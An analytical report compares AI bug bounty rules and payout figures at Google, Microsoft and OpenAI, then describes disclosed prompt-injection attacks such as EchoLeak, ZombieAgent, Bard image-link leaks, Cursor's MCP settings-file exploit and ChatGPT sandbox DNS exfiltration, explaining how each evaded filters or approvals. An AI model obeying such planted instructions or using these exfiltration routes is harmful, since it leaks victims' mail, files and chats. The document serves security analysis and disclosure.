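| Inferential information disclosure | $15,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
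| Model manipulation | $15,000 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Information disclosure | Not listed | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Improper access control | Not listed | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Code injection | Not listed | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |

Only two of the 14 vulnerability types Microsoft now lists are specific to AI, and the top reward for each is little more than half of what it was in 2023. Microsoft raised its awards in November 2024, so the cut probably came later. It now pays the same for a critical prompt injection as for critical cross-site scripting, a long-familiar flaw in which an attacker gets a website to run code in a visitor's browser. It pays almost four times as much for critical code injection.

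Because Microsoft pays by severity and type, researchers earn more by looking for ordinary flaws in the software around Copilot's model, and Microsoft's later data may well contain more of these flaws for that reason alone. Microsoft also pays only the highest award when a report fits several types, so someone who has used a prompt injection to read private data has a reason to describe it as information disclosure. That description would be accurate, but the injection might then be missing from a count by type.

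Microsoft removed model manipulation in September 2025 to match its severity classification, which no longer lists the type. This change had a more direct effect, since the count for model manipulation can only end in that month.

Paying for moderate flaws probably drew some attention to obscure attacks. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was part of a model's training data. For a model trained on hospital files, that could reveal that someone had been a patient. Microsoft rates this as moderate when the data is confidential. It gives the same rating to property inference, which reveals a fact about the data as a whole, such as the proportion of records in a sensitive class. Microsoft paid nothing for either at that rating before February 2025, and $1,000 each is still unlikely to attract many specialists.

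For attacks like these, severity depends on how confidential the exposed information is. Reconstructing confidential training records or getting a model to reveal another user's confidential input is rated important. Stealing a confidential model is rated critical. This ordering only partly fits the guess that companies take threats to their own property especially seriously, because no-click theft of a customer's data is also rated critical.

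Google and Microsoft both accept reports of model theft but define it differently. Microsoft's example is an attacker who builds a functionally equivalent copy of a model by collecting its answers. Google's 2023 criteria covered only extraction of the exact architecture or weights, so such a copy would not have qualified. A tally of policies that accept "model extraction", such as the one Piao and colleagues made, counts both companies without showing this difference.

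Microsoft treats content issues more like Google does. Its classification lists 11 areas of concern, including hate speech, self-harm and help with chemical or biological weapons. People can report most of these through the usual portal by selecting "AI derived harm", and Microsoft decides whether each report is in scope for investigation. But Microsoft gives content issues no severity rating, which the bounty requires, so reports of them earn nothing under the Copilot program. Any count of flaws by severity will also omit them.

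The bounty also excludes types of vulnerability for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations". A company usually looks for a broad mitigation after it has seen the same weakness many times. If it then stops paying for new examples, paid reports will fall just when the company considers the weakness widespread. Outsiders could easily mistake that fall for a sign that the weakness has become less common.

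Microsoft also excludes flaws in OpenAI's models, which its assistants have used, and asks researchers to report them to OpenAI. OpenAI's public programs don't pay for jailbreaks, so a jailbreak found in Copilot may not appear in either company's bounty figures.

Microsoft has also narrowed parts of its scope. In 2023 it accepted reports of flaws that revealed Bing's internal workings and prompts, but it now excludes attacks that aim to leak the system prompt. A drop in accepted reports of prompt leaks between 2023 and 2026 would therefore not show that Copilot protects its system prompt better than Bing did.

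Microsoft made the latest change on October 20, 2026. Earlier in the year, it graded reports as high, medium or low in quality, and a critical inference manipulation flaw earned $8,000, $5,000 or $2,000 accordingly. Now complete reports earn the full amount and incomplete ones earn a tenth of it, so the same flaw earns $8,000 or $800. For critical code injection, the lowest reward fell from $10,000 to $3,000. The new rule should discourage people from sending in half-finished reports, which is useful when automated submissions are increasing. It also makes rewards from before and after the change harder to compare. If Microsoft's average reward changes in 2027, readers will need to know how many reports were incomplete before they can draw conclusions about the severity of the flaws.

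All this applies to the consumer version of Copilot, which researchers must test with a personal account. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work and school accounts, can be connected to an organization's email and documents, so a successful injection there could be more damaging. Microsoft ran a bounty specifically for it from February 17 to March 18, 2026, open only to participants in a live hacking event. The bounty paid for critical and important flaws but not moderate ones, and it excluded flaws in agents that customers had designed insecurely and flaws that Microsoft addressed by changing its documentation rather than its code. A burst of findings about Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026 would therefore be due in large part to the timing of the bounty. Outside such events, Microsoft may still pay for a report under its standard award policy, which can cover submissions that no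 individual program accepts.

### OpenAI

OpenAI launched its original bug bounty program on Bugcrowd in April 2023. According to TechTarget, most flaws could earn $200 to $6,500, with a maximum of $20,000. The rules generally excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses, but these could still qualify if they had an additional security impact verifiable on a service in scope. A researcher who used a prompt to steal another customer's data could therefore have made a case for payment even in 2023. However, the rules did not name that attack, and few people are likely to spend weeks on something that a general exclusion seems to cover.

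In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum reward for exceptional critical findings to $100,000 and introduced temporary bonuses for particular kinds of flaw, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000* reports that the first bonus ran until April 30 and covered access control flaws in the three highest of Bugcrowd's five severity levels. These flaws include the kind that Kaur studied. Because the bonus lasted only about five weeks, it may explain any increase in such reports that spring, and a drop the following month might only mean that researchers had hurried to submit what they had.

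OpenAI can also assign CVEs for its own products. Its policy, published that November, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model safety failures (OpenAI, 2025). The company will generally assign a CVE to a flaw in software it distributes, such as a program that customers install, but generally not to one on its own servers. The flaw must also be exploitable and important. Misconfigurations and changes that only add another layer of defense don't qualify.

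Most people use ChatGPT through OpenAI's servers, so a prompt injection that made it leak a customer's files could be serious and earn a reward but never receive a CVE. A less serious flaw in a coding tool that runs on the customer's computer could receive one. OpenAI's CVEs therefore mainly cover conventional flaws in installed software, and they can't show whether those flaws are more common than failures in the hosted products. The policy also comes close to breaking the CVE Program's rule on cloud products, though the word "generally" lets OpenAI make exceptions.

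The policy is also limited to flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers now use its models to find vulnerabilities and test fixes in a project called Defense Factory. The flaws they find probably won't receive CVEs under this policy. If the project does well, outside researchers will have fewer flaws left to find, and the public count could fall even as the total number of flaws found rises.

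The part of OpenAI's rules that most concerns AI is the Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026. It covers agents, which are products that act for a user, such as by browsing the web or sending a message. Its leading category, third-party prompt injection and data exfiltration, covers indirect injections that reliably make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Google's categories do not name this technique. OpenAI's rules also cover agents connected to other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data. Researchers who test such a connection must follow the other service's terms, which may rule out some attacks that a criminal would try.

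Two more categories concern agents. One covers agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and the other covers any other harmful action by an agent, if the harm is plausible and material. Neither requires an attacker, so an agent that deleted its user's files through a misunderstanding might qualify, although this would not usually be considered a security flaw. OpenAI also pays for reports of responses that reveal proprietary information about how its models reason, and of ways around its controls on automated use and suspended accounts.

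OpenAI's public program still excludes jailbreaks, though a private one offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI decides case by case on reports that fit none of the named categories, looking for a direct path to user harm and "discrete remediation steps". Weaknesses that no one knows how to fix are therefore unlikely to qualify, and OpenAI's data will probably cover them less well than weaknesses that engineers can repair.

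OpenAI's 50% threshold for injections has a similar effect. Microsoft asks that a flaw be reproducible on the latest version of the product, but it sets no success rate. An attack that worked four times in ten could therefore qualify for Microsoft's bounty but not for OpenAI's. If better defenses cut the success rate of most injections from 60% to 40%, OpenAI would accept far fewer reports, even though attacks would still succeed two-thirds as often as before.

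The Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, according to the technology journalist Tom Quinn, against a maximum of $100,000 in the security program at the time. OpenAI may move a report from one program to the other, and the division between them isn't always obvious. Under the safety rules, researchers should use the security program if a flaw gives users access to data beyond their permissions. An attacker who reads someone's mail through a hijacked agent effectively has such access, but the rules explicitly list third-party injection as a safety category. A researcher would naturally prefer the security program, which has the higher maximum. The two programs' report totals therefore depend partly on where OpenAI's staff send borderline cases.

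OpenAI increased its security rewards again in November 2026. According to Pogorelec, the middle of the reward range for a flaw rated medium, high or critical is now, on average, over four times what it was. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base limit for exceptional findings is still $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. High-quality reports receive a multiplier, and a five-tier loyalty program gives larger bonuses to researchers in higher tiers.

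OpenAI will also run short campaigns that pay extra for testing newly launched features. Researchers will then search a new feature more in its first weeks than an old one, which may make the new feature look less secure in the data than it is. The increase in rewards also has no clear start date, because OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports still waiting for a reward and promised to make up the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days, so some flaws from October earned November rates. The increase applies to security rewards, so it also gives researchers more reason to look for ordinary flaws than for hijacked agents.

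### The same stolen email in three programs

Suppose each company has an assistant that can read and send its user's mail. An attacker sends the user a message with hidden instructions to forward the latest email to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant follows them. The attack works eight times in ten. A researcher tries it on a test account and sends each company a complete report.

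Google would most likely classify the flaw as sensitive data exfiltration, since one of its examples is almost the same attack. A panel could also argue that it is a rogue action, because sending an unwanted message changes the account. Bonuses can multiply Google's top reward by 1.5, from $20,000 to $30,000. If they apply equally to data exfiltration, the maximum reward for that category is $22,500.

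Microsoft classifies the injection as inference manipulation and would rate it critical if asking for a summary doesn't count as user interaction. If the user also had to click a link, Microsoft would lower the rating to important and halve the reward. OpenAI would accept the report because the attack works more than half the time, but it would generally not assign a CVE if the flaw was on its servers.

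Each company would record one flaw, but a search of their reward categories for "prompt injection" would find only the one at OpenAI.

| | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Copilot Bounty Program | Safety Bug Bounty |
| Accepted | Yes, because it steals a victim's data | Yes, because it harms someone other than the attacker | Yes, because it hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time |
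| Likely name | Sensitive data exfiltration | Inference manipulation | Third-party prompt injection and data exfiltration |
| Other possible name | Rogue action | Information disclosure | A security flaw, if OpenAI moves the report |
| Top reward under the likely name | $15,000 before bonuses | $8,000 | $7,500 |
| Top reward under the other name | $20,000 before bonuses | $12,000 | $30,000 before bonuses, if critical but not exceptional |

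## What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have published about their findings

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI use different names for their categories of reports, but they mostly publish the total number of reports they received or rewarded and the total amount they paid. These totals appear in yearly reviews, in announcements after hacking events and on OpenAI's pages at Bugcrowd. They are hard to compare because some count every report received while others count only those that earned money, and because the companies often combine figures for AI products with other figures.

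### Google's open program and its events

In its review of 2024, Google said it had received over 150 reports and paid over $55,000 in its first year of AI bug bounties, and that one in six reports had led to "key improvements". That is about 25 reports. The total counts reports received, so it may include mistakes and duplicates. Google did not explain what it counted as an improvement, or whether it paid only for the reports that led to one.

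Google had also held a live hacking event, where invited researchers attack chosen products together over a few days. The researchers targeted products built on language models, submitted 35 reports and earned more than $87,000 in rewards. That money must be separate from the $55,000, because it is a larger sum.

In April 2025 Google held what it called its first dedicated AI event, in Tokyo. Google reported in its review of 2025 that researchers filed over 70 reports and earned over $400,000 in rewards. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* and the German technology news site heise online's *Google* both describe the 70 as valid reports. If "filed" and "valid" are both correct, nearly all the reports submitted in Tokyo passed triage.

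Dividing the money by the reports gives a rough average for each. The table adds Google's other events of 2025 for comparison.

| Where the reports came from | Reports | Paid | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open program, AI reports, first year | Over 150 | Over $55,000 | About $370 |
| Event on language model products | 35 | Over $87,000 | About $2,500 |
| Tokyo, AI, April 2025 | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
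| Sunnyvale, cloud, June 2025 | 130 | $1,600,000 | About $12,300 |
| Las Vegas, August 2025 | 77 | $380,000 | About $4,900 |
| Mexico City, AI, Android, cloud and other targets, October 2025 | 107 | $566,000 | About $5,300 |

Reports in Tokyo earned, on average, more than 15 times as much as reports in the open program's first year. Invited experts may find far more serious flaws, or AI flaws may have become more serious by 2025, but the difference could also have more ordinary explanations.

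Much of the gap probably comes from reports that earned nothing. If Google paid only for the 25 or so reports that led to improvements, those earned about $2,200 each on average, close to the $2,500 average at the language model event. In that case, Google paid about the same for a useful report in both places, and the open program received many more reports that were not useful. Invited researchers usually know the rules well and have little reason to spend an event on something out of scope. But Google may also have paid small amounts for reports that led to no improvement. If so, the average paid report in the open program earned less than $2,200, and the event paid better.

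Tokyo's average is still 2.6 times $2,200. Higher reward rates could explain some of the difference, because Google raised its rewards for many ordinary security flaws in July 2024, and flaws in AI products can earn those rewards. Google may also have paid bonuses at the event. The experts may have found worse flaws, either because they were more skilled or because Google directed them to its most sensitive products. Nobody outside Google can separate these causes without knowing the severity of each report.

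With only 35 reports, a few large rewards can also greatly raise the average. Google associates one write-up, "We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000", with the language model event. If all of that money came from the event, one team earned more than half of the $87,000, and the typical report earned much less than the average of about $2,500.

Google's cloud figures suggest that the gap has little to do with AI. Google processed 1,774 cloud reports in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*, and TechRadar puts the cloud payments at $3.57 million. If those totals include the Sunnyvale event, the other 1,644 reports earned about $1,200 each, a tenth of the event's average. If they don't, reports outside the event earned about $2,000 each, a sixth of the event's average. Either way, cloud reports from the event also earned several times more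 than the others. Tokyo's average was unremarkable among the four events of 2025 and less than half of Sunnyvale's.

### Google's AI totals

Google and the press have also published running totals for AI, and these do not fit together.

The earliest figure is $430,000, which Infosecurity Magazine attributes to a Google post of October 6, 2025, and describes as all the AI-related rewards since Google created its abuse program. But the open program's first year, the language model event and Tokyo add up to more than $542,000. Without the language model event, the total is still $455,000. The $430,000 must exclude some of the money that researchers earned at events, or Google had not finished paying for Tokyo when it published the figure. Late payments are plausible because Google first reported $458,000 for the Mexico City event, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live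 Hacking Event*, then raised that by $108,000 for the same 107 reports in its review of the year.

Google's review of 2025 exists in a short version and an extended one, which appeared on its Security Engineering blog with reports from the individual programs, including the AI program. News outlets printed AI totals that are not in the short version and presumably come from the long one, but they disagree about what the totals mean:

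- TechRadar reports that the AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which opened in October 2025, had paid $350,000, and that this brought all AI-related payments to $890,000.
- heise online gives the new program $390,000, and describes the $890,000 as payments for AI flaws in 2025.
- SecurityWeek reports that Google paid the whole $890,000 through the AI program.

The $350,000 and $390,000 figures appear to measure the same thing, so at least one outlet probably made an error. SecurityWeek may have loosely attributed a year's AI payments to the program that now handles them.

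If the $890,000 covers every year since 2023, it should equal the earlier $430,000 plus the new program's payments. That sum is $780,000 with TechRadar's figure for the new program and $820,000 with heise online's, which leaves $110,000 or $70,000 unaccounted for. If the $890,000 covers 2025 alone, the gap is larger, because some of the $430,000 dates from before 2025 and shouldn't be counted.

Several things could explain the gap between the totals. Google may not have counted the AI rewards from its Mexico City event, which also covered other products, under the new program. Google also added reward categories for AI features to its Chrome program in 2025. According to heise online, researchers in the Android program found logic errors in the version of Gemini that runs on phones, some of which bypassed the lock screen. Google might count such flaws under Android, AI or both. The published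 figures don't show which explanation is correct, so the totals can't be reconciled.

Google paid $17.1 million across all its programs in 2025, so AI accounted for at most about 5% of the money, even if all $890,000 in AI rewards was paid that year. That share is a poor measure of how secure Google's AI products are, because Google pays less for most AI flaws than for the worst ordinary ones and had run any AI program for only two years.

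Google had paid at least $350,000 through the new program by the time of the review, compared with $430,000 in the two years before. The apparent acceleration may reflect the program's higher top rewards and the Mexico City event held alongside its opening. None of these accounts includes the number of reports that earned rewards, so the total could come from many minor flaws or a few that earned large rewards.

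### Microsoft's cloud and AI figures

Microsoft's main source of figures is Zero Day Quest, a yearly contest with an open qualifying challenge and a live event for selected researchers. Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025) reports more than 600 submissions and more than $1.6 million in awards across both stages. The targets were "Copilot and Cloud", and Microsoft did not give separate figures for each.

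The 2026 contest drew almost 700 submissions and awarded $2.3 million, again across both stages, according to WindPress' *Zero Day Quest 2026*, a repost of Microsoft's announcement. Microsoft said the contest helped it find and fix more than 80 high-impact cloud and AI vulnerabilities. If each came from a different submission, about one submission in nine described a high-impact flaw. It is less clear what happened to the rest, but some will have been duplicates or mistakes, and others real flaws with smaller effects.

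Unlike Google, Microsoft described the kinds of weakness that researchers found. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest* quotes the company on "weaknesses in identity controls or tenant isolation". Identity controls establish who is making a request and what that person may do. Tenant isolation keeps each customer's area of a shared cloud service separate, so a failure can let one customer reach another's data. Microsoft also mentioned exposed credentials and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests that the attacker could not send directly.

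All of these weaknesses are common in cloud services that contain no language model. Microsoft's AI products may well fail mostly in the same ways as other software, but the contest results don't establish this, because only one of the five bounty programs it covered, Copilot, is specifically about AI. The others were Azure (Microsoft's cloud platform), Dynamics 365 and Power Platform (its business software), Identity, and Microsoft 365. If most of the 80 flaws were in Azure and the identity services, readers could learn almost nothing about Copilot from Microsoft's description. The published count would be the same whether two or 70 of the flaws involved AI.

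Microsoft has a reasonable case for not separating AI flaws from cloud flaws. Copilot runs on Microsoft's cloud and uses its identity system, so a faulty permission check that exposes another company's Copilot conversations is both kinds of flaw, and separate counts would have to assign it to one category. Microsoft could still publish the number of flaws that affected Copilot and note the overlap, since it already assigns each report to a bounty program in order to pay for it.

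Microsoft's yearly totals are broader still, and they include the Zero Day Quest money, so adding the contest would count it twice. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026), Microsoft paid more than $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports from 562 researchers between July 2025 and June 2026. SecurityWeek put the previous year's total at $17 million, paid to 344 researchers. During the later year, Microsoft also extended its bounties to open-source components and other companies' code, and AI tools increased the number of reports in the second half of that year.

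These totals cover everything from Windows to Azure. The largest single award, $200,000, was probably not for a flaw in Copilot, because ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* gives a limit of $100,000 for flaws in the cloud programs and Zero Day Quest, and $250,000 for flaws in software that runs on customers' own machines.

Microsoft's average payouts also show that dividing money by reports can mislead. The 2026 contest paid about $3,300 per submission, while the company as a whole paid about $7,900 per eligible report. The contest drew some of the world's best researchers, so its average is probably lower because it includes submissions that earned nothing, rather than because the flaws were less valuable. If the rewarded submissions earned $7,900 each, the $2.3 million would have paid for about 290 of them, or two in five of all submissions.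 Microsoft's $3,300 is also not comparable with Google's $5,700 for Tokyo, because anyone could enter the qualifying challenge and most of the products were different.

Although Copilot has its own bounty program, it has no separate line in these published results.

### OpenAI's rewarded flaws

OpenAI's totals are easier to interpret in one respect, because they count only reports that earned a reward. Bugcrowd displays a running count on the program's page. A day after the program opened in April 2023, the page showed 14 rewarded flaws and an average payment of $1,287.50 (Fortune, 2023). eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reports that the count had reached 209 when OpenAI raised its maximum reward in March 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports a count of 409 a year later.

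OpenAI rewarded about nine flaws a month over the first two years of its bug bounty program and about 17 a month over the third. By then OpenAI had more products, including agents, and offered more for the best findings, and researchers had better tools, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that its products became less secure. The count excludes reports that OpenAI accepted but didn't pay for and flaws that its own staff found.

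The 409 flaws are in OpenAI's products but not necessarily in its AI, because the security program covers websites, accounts and programming interfaces as well as chatbots. The total could include a faulty password reset on OpenAI's website but not a jailbreak with no other security effect. Some of the flaws may have begun with a prompt injection, but the total doesn't show how many.

Quinn reported 417 rewarded flaws in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, a few days after the count of 409. This appears to be the latest published total. Quinn also reported an average payment of $590.95 over the previous three months. That is near the bottom of the $200 to $6,500 range that OpenAI set in 2023 for most flaws, so most of the rewarded flaws were probably minor.

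At the year's average rate, OpenAI would have rewarded about 50 flaws in those three months, for roughly $30,000 in total. It could not have paid its $100,000 maximum even once, because one such reward would need at least 169 others in the same period to bring the average down to $590.95, even if those others earned nothing. Either nobody reported an exceptional flaw that winter, or OpenAI had not yet paid for it. OpenAI could still have paid a few rewards of several thousand dollars if most of the others were close to the minimum.

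Low payments are weaker evidence about severity when comparing different companies. OpenAI's average payment was below the $1,000 that Microsoft pays for a complete report of a moderate prompt injection in Copilot. But if Microsoft had received OpenAI's 50 or so reports that winter, it might have rejected many of them and paid more for the rest, making its average higher for the same flaws.

The $590.95 average also predates the November 2026 reward increase, which Pogorelec puts at more than fourfold on average for all but minor flaws. If future averages exceed $2,000, the higher reward rates could explain most of the increase. Higher rates might also attract better researchers who find more severe flaws, and the average alone would not show how much of the increase came from rates and how much from severity.

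OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has a much shorter record. A few days after it opened in March 2026, Quinn found two rewarded reports, with an average reward of $500. Quinn does not describe the reports, and two are too few to draw conclusions from. Because this program has the category for hijacked agents, a later count from it would be more informative about AI weaknesses than another hundred flaws in the security program.

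### Kinds of flaw in the published figures

Very few of these numbers are broken down by class of weakness. Google's review of 2024 mentions prompt injection leading to data exfiltration only in the title of a researcher's write-up. TechRadar says Google's new AI program focuses on prompt injection, data exfiltration and rogue behavior, but this describes the reports Google asked for, not those it received. Microsoft names identity, isolation, credentials and request forgery, but it gives no count for any of them and doesn't separate AI from cloud. OpenAI doesn't break down its security totals by class.

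These totals therefore don't show what share of any company's AI findings were prompt injections, or whether data theft was more common than unwanted actions. Prompt injection may be the leading flaw in AI products, or most of their flaws may be ordinary web and cloud flaws, but either claim needs other evidence. Microsoft's description comes closest to supporting the second claim, but it covers products in which AI may have played a small part.

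The companies already have much of the information because they classify reports to set rewards. A table of paid reports by category would take little work to produce, although the reward rules would affect its counts. Companies may worry that a count such as three email thefts through a flagship assistant would make headlines, or that it would direct attackers to a weakness with no complete fix. Combining counts from several years or products would reduce both risks.

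Google has disclosed some of this data for another program, which covers its open-source software. In 2025 it received 192 reports and rewarded 62 of them, for just under $330,000, according to heise online. About a third of reports therefore earned money, and the average payment was about $5,300 per rewarded report, or $1,700 per report received. For Google's AI products, the nearest equivalent is still the figure of one report in six from the first year.

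OpenAI maintains a public page of its confirmed CVEs, which cover a small part of its findings. The page links to advisories that describe individual flaws, which readers could sort by class. But it will have little on ChatGPT itself, because OpenAI limits which flaws receive a CVE.

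## How prompt injection combines with ordinary software flaws

Companies' bug bounty totals rarely show what the paid flaws in AI products were, but researchers have described some flaws in detail after vendors fixed them. Most of these attacks require several weaknesses. Typically, an attacker's text reaches the model, and the model follows it, using whatever the victim has allowed the product to read or do. An ordinary control, such as a link filter or a request for the user's approval, must then also fail before the attacker can steal data or run a command.

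### Answers that carry data out

In September 2023 Google gave its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, access to users' documents and email. *Hacking Google Bard*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, soon described an attack that used untrusted text in a Google Doc. An attacker could share the document with a victim without asking. When the victim brought it into a conversation, its text made Bard leak words from that conversation through the address of an image, as in the first version of Thacker's email attack.

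Bard's page had a control against this called a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a browser may load images and other material. Google's list included its own domains, but the public can run small programs on some of them, so an attacker could still control an address on the list.

Around the same time, two other researchers found nearly the same flaw with email instead of documents. Google paid them $20,000 and a $1,337 bonus for it, according to Carta (2024) in *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000*. They had typed the instructions into Bard themselves, so an attack on a stranger would also have needed a way to get the instructions into the victim's Bard conversation, such as the shared document.

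Google confirmed within a month that it had fixed the document attack. Its policy hadn't changed and Bard still displayed images, so Embrace The Red guessed that Google was now filtering data out of image addresses. WithSecure Labs' *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin* later found that Gemini still followed instructions in an attacker's email. But by then Google had blocked the automatic ways of getting data out, so the attack worked only if the victim trusted Gemini's message and handed over a confidential code.

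EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an attack similar to the one on Bard. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the attacker only had to send an email. To answer a question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats for relevant material. An ordinary question could therefore bring the attacker's email into the model's input along with confidential documents. Researchers call such an attack zero-click because the victim doesn't have to open or click anything.

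Several controls failed in turn. A classifier meant to catch injections missed the email, which read like instructions to an employee. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers recognized only some link formats. The content security policy then let the browser contact a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address, including the attacker's. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Microsoft's fix to May 2025 and reports that Copilot now removes from incoming outside content both embedded images and the kind of links the filter missed.

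OpenAI had to fix this kind of data leak twice. In an attack called ShadowLeak, the security company Radware showed that a malicious email could make ChatGPT's research agent add private details to a web address and open it. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open addresses only exactly as it received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company got around this restriction by supplying many complete addresses and having ChatGPT leak the data through its choice of which ones to open. The attack could reach the user's chat history and connected services such as Gmail and Google Drive.

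ZombieAgent also exploited a gap in OpenAI's restrictions: ChatGPT could not use its memory feature after using a connected service in the same chat, but it could use a connected service after using memory. A malicious file could therefore plant an instruction in memory that made ChatGPT leak data in later chats. Radware reported the flaws through Bugcrowd in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them 81 days later. Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that ChatGPT's agent is no longer allowed to open links from emails, with some exceptions.

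A model's output can also carry an attack into the victim's browser. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) cites a case of cross-site scripting in which a prompt led the chatbot DeepSeek to write a script that the web page then ran. Many websites check for such scripts in what users type but not in the text their own AI produces.

### Missing checks on access and approval

Three of the four flaws that Carta describes needed no injection. Joseph Thacker, his teammate at the event, found one of them in Bard's image feature. The server didn't check whether an image belonged to the person asking about it, so Bard would describe someone else's picture, including any text in it. Kaur counted flaws of this kind in ordinary web software.

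The other two were in Google's cloud console, which was part of the event because it had new AI features. A request that repeated one element a million times kept a server busy for almost two minutes. Google paid $1,000 for this and a $5,000 bonus for the event's "coolest bug". The researchers then asked how Google signed such requests, and an engineer checked and found that the secret key was an ordinary sentence written into the code. Google's staff debated whether an outsider could exploit this, then paid $1,000.

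Carta lists payments totaling $28,337 for these flaws, about three-quarters of it for the email theft, but gives no figure for the image flaw. The three-person team earned all of its $50,000 at Google's language model event, more than half of what Google paid there.

User approval was the control that failed in the code editor Cursor. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) gives the example of a developer who has connected Cursor to the chat service Slack through MCP. An attacker posts a message in a public channel. When Cursor's agent reads it, the message causes the agent to change a settings file that lists programs to start. Cursor starts new entries automatically with the developer's privileges, so the attacker can run any command on the developer's computer.

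The published accounts differ on what went wrong. Abu reports that Cursor saved the agent's suggested change and ran the command before the developer could accept or reject the change. The CVE Program's public record, *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), describes a narrower flaw, in which Cursor asked for approval before editing such a file but not before creating one. Cursor merged a patch the day after Aim Labs reported the flaw in July 2025.

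Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* describes a later flaw that gave attackers another way to reach the same file. Cursor's protection distinguished between uppercase and lowercase letters in file names, but some computers ignore the difference. An injection could change the capitalization of the file name to get past the protection, then change the settings and run code. Cursor fixed this in version 1.7.

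Sometimes a product doesn't check where a prompt comes from. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes links containing a prompt that ChatGPT could run as soon as the page opened. The prompt could, for example, save an instruction to the user's ChatGPT memory. OpenAI's fix included checking which site a request came from, a standard web defense.

### Gaps between sealed environments

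ChatGPT runs code in containers, which are environments sealed off from the internet and from other users. Two attacks disclosed in 2026 got data out of them.

OpenAI had blocked direct connections from the container to the internet but still allowed DNS lookups, which translate website names into numerical addresses. A lookup can pass the requested name to outside servers, so an attacker who controls one of them can receive data hidden in the name. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains that the untrusted text could be a prompt copied from a website or the built-in instructions of a custom version of ChatGPT that an attacker had published. The attacker could then receive the user's messages, details from uploaded files, and the model's conclusions.

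In one demonstration, a custom version of ChatGPT built as a "personal doctor" sent out a patient's name and medical assessment. ChatGPT normally asks for approval before a custom version sends data to an outside service, but no request appeared in this case.

OpenAI finished its fix in February 2026 and told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. Under the usual rules, a program could label a report of this flaw a duplicate, so the report would not be included in a count of rewarded flaws.

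The attack disclosed in September 2026 crossed from one customer's account to another. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) attributes it to an internal service that delivered software packages to ChatGPT's containers. Containers from different accounts shared the service, so an attacker could use it to send commands to a victim's session. An instruction planted in the victim's chat made ChatGPT fetch and run those commands while it answered the visible question as usual.

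eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* notes that the possible loss depended on what the session could already access. In Check Point's demonstration, that included the victim's Gmail. OpenAI shut down the internal service, according to ThreatCluster's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Enables Gmail Data Theft via Hidden Channel* (2026).

Both attacks are hard to classify as direct or indirect injection, because a victim may paste in the harmful text without knowing what it does. A triager who looked only at who submitted the prompt could mistake the victim for the attacker and reject the report.

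### One case under several labels

The table classifies these cases by Google's effect categories (applied as if every product were Google's), the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, and CWE. An asterisk marks a CWE label that comes from a CVE record or an advisory. The other labels are judgments based on the published descriptions, and another analyst could reasonably choose differently.

| Case | Google's effect category | OWASP category | CWE |
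|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, documents and email | Sensitive data exfiltration | Prompt injection; improper output handling | 1427, prompt injection; 942, permissive cross-domain policy |
| Gemini, confidential code | Phishing enablement | Prompt injection | 1427, prompt injection |
| EchoLeak | Sensitive data exfiltration | Prompt injection; excessive agency; improper output handling | 74, injection*; 918, server-side request forgery |
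| ChatGPT, ZombieAgent | Sensitive data exfiltration; context manipulation | Prompt injection; excessive agency | 1427, prompt injection; 693, protection mechanism failure |
| DeepSeek, script in an answer | Depends on what the script does | Prompt injection; improper output handling | 79, cross-site scripting |
| Bard, other users' images | Access control bypass | Sensitive information disclosure | 639, authorization bypass |
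| Google Cloud, overloaded server | Cross-user denial of service | No clear match | 400, uncontrolled resource consumption |
| Google Cloud, signing key | No clear match | No clear match | 321, hard-coded cryptographic key |
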